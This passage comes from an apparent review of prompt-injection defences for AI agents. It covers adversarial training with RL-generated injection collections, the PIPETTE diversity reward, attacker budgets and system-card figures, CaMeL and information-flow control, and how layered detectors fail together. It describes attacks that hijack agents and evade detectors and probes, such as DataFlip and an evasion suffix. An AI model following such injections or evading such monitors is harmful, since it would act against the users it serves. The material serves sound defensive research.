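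SecAlign also has difficulty generalising. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* reports that attacks on BIPIA's coding task succeeded 82% of the time against SecAlign, compared with 83% against an undefended model.

He and colleagues tested whether training on more attacks is an effective remedy. They used RL-Hammer and PISmith to attack two small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained each model on each collection of injections in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken on clean data. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. To test the trained models, they ran three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks and recorded the result of the most successful one. The table also includes a collection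 from their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected, Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Attacks collected, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
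| Tasks hijacked after supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B gave a clearly weaker defence with PISmith's 7,132 attacks than with a collection of 4,282. This is the study's most striking result, but it's only one comparison, and with 40 tasks, even 19 against 11 could be partly luck. PISmith's collection also did worse in both Llama comparisons, by one or two tasks, but slightly better with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest and gave the best defence every time, so the study doesn't show that more attacks do harm, though it suggests that the number of attacks is a poor guide to how much a model learns from them.

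He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it gets rewarded for using the same trick on every task. RL-Hammer and PISmith encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so a tool can score well by adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE-Red measures variety by strategy instead. One LLM describes how each successful injection redirected the agent. The system condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of 32 basic strategies, and another LLM grades how completely the dictionary explains a new injection, on a scale $E$ from 0 to 1. The attack tool then gets an extra reward of

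$$r = \text{success} \times (1 - E),$$

where success is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it didn't. A reworded old trick has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new trick also stops paying after a while. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and the collections differed in size as well as variety, so the explanation is plausible rather than proven.

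Supervised fine-tuning on the RL-Hammer collection also made the models less useful, cutting success on clean tasks from 40% to 15% for Llama and from 62% to 49% for Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues suggest that models learn to give up whenever the data contains anything phrased as a command.

Their full method tries to prevent this. It trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the data contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request. It also scores every word $y$ that the agent writes by

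$$\log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to follow the injection})}.$$

The score is positive for words that the model would be more likely to write if someone had pointed out the injection and told it to carry on. The agent therefore learns which parts of its response went wrong, instead of only that the task failed. After this training, both small models did slightly better on clean tasks than before.

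The hardened agents also held up fairly well against searches that rewrote the injection up to about 250 times per task. The more successful search hijacked the agent using OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of the 40 tasks before training and on four after it. The number fell from 28 to two with Qwen3.6-27B and from seven to one with Llama. The test was hard in one respect, because He and colleagues chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B.

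The test was easy in another respect, because the model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters and its instructions didn't mention PIPETTE's method. The searches adapted to the agent's responses, but nobody designed an attack specifically for this defence, as Choudhary and colleagues did with DataFlip. The practice tasks also shared some tools and some attacker goals with AgentDojo. The 10% for GPT-OSS-20B is therefore a good result against a persistent but rather weak attacker, and a stronger attacker would presumably do better.

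### Resistance figures and the attacker's budget

Large developers harden their models in a similar way. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent and patch them before criminals use them. *AutoPI* notes that the testing pipeline for Gemini 4 rewards novel techniques, but that Google did not publish how many techniques the pipeline covered. The reasoning in the PIPETTE study implies that a buyer would want that number.

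Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how the agent did against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. The number of attempts can change the picture completely. If a model resists 99% of single attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds with probability

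$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

A resistance figure in a system card, the safety report a developer releases with a new model, therefore means little without the attacker's budget. Willison (2026) points to a short section on injection in the system card for GPT-5.6 and thinks that developers' training makes these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, and says that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If the 6,000 attempts were independent, they would put the success rate of further attempts of the same kind below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but this bound would not apply to better attackers.

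A public competition gives some idea of what attackers can do with a larger budget. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people sent more than 272,000 attacks to 13 frontier models, or about 21,000 per model. They tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and succeeded at least once against every model. The company Gray Swan ran the competition and designed it with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

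### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

System-level defences assume that attackers will sometimes hijack the backend LLM. CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a language similar to Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the plan needs, but can't use tools.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of unread email. The plan fetches the emails, passes them to the quarantined model and displays the output. If the stranger's email tells the assistant to send a message to all the user's contacts, no message is sent, because the plan contains no step that sends anything and the model that read the email can't add one. Learning how to fool a detector wouldn't help the stranger get that message sent.

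The stranger can still influence the summary, because the quarantined model might follow the injected instruction and write a reply containing the malicious link, which the user would see. Attackers can also misuse actions that the plan allows, as *PromptLocate* points out. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email, the plan has to include a payment, and a forged bill can supply the account number.

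Information-flow control addresses the forged bill by tracking where each piece of data came from. The software labels the email's contents as untrusted, and anything computed from them inherits the label. A rule can then allow the assistant to display an untrusted account number but require it to ask the user before paying into that account. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so no wording in the email can override it. However, writing the rules gets difficult when the user's tasks keep changing. If too many actions need approval, the user will probably start approving them without looking.

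These designs are less flexible. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, so it can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the right actions depend on untrusted text. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B completed 56 of 97 clean tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it, while Llama completed 40 with it and 39 without it. Under attack, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks from 44% to 37% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 28% for Llama. These losses look small, but both models are weak and fail many of the tasks anyway, so a stronger model could lose more from a rigid plan.

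Checking the output can also be very effective if the operator knows what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, attacks eventually broke every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour, but a filter in the application's code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter searched each response for the application's secret before delivery. Known-answer detection also searches an output for a known string, but here the string is what the attacker wants to extract, so getting the model to print it triggers the filter. The method suits passwords much better than phishing, because malicious replies in phishing share no fixed string to search for.

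### Detectors as one layer among several

A detector can still be useful in front of such a system. DataSentinel catches many ordinary injections at a low false positive rate on some kinds of data, and each alarm gives the operator a log entry to investigate. If an operator adds more detectors, their miss rates can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. In that case, two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss 1%.

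This works only if the misses are independent. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}),$$

and if B misses everything that A misses, adding B achieves nothing. Running DataSentinel twice with different keys is close to this case, because a DataFlip text that passes the first check will usually pass the second.

Defence layers that use the same model can also miss the same attacks. *PlanFlip* (2026), a study of attacks on the planning stage of multi-agent systems, tested two checks in which the model under attack also reviewed the work. The checks did well with some models but failed badly with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whose own biases kept them from detecting the attack. Each combination had only 20 trials. Using a different model for the check is sensible, but it won't stop every attack. DataFlip evaded a detection LLM from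 Mistral and hijacked backend LLMs from four other developers, because it exploits the ability to follow instructions, which they all have.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that several independent signals are harder to evade together than a stronger version of one signal. The probe experiment in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* gives this some support. The suffix that halved the probe's detection rate only lowered that of ProtectAI's text classifier from 62.5% to 60%. If the two detectors missed attacks independently, together they would have caught about 79% of attacks with the suffix added, compared with 47.5% for the probe alone. Their false alarms would also add up, to almost 10% of clean inputs. However, the attacker in this experiment was trying to evade only the probe, and one who knew about both detectors would search for a suffix that evades both.

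Adding detectors, even independent ones, only lengthens the search for an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose each of two detectors misses one wording in ten, independently. An attacker who sends random wordings then needs about 100 attempts on average to pass both, instead of ten to pass one. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it until the operator notices.

A limit on actions complements a detector better than another detector does, because wording that evades the detector doesn't remove the limit. The limit also lets the operator respond to alarms less drastically. The assistant can leave a flagged email out of any task that sends messages or moves money, and show the user the original, instead of deleting the email. A false alarm then takes the user a minute of reading, and an attack the detector misses still can't send anything without approval.
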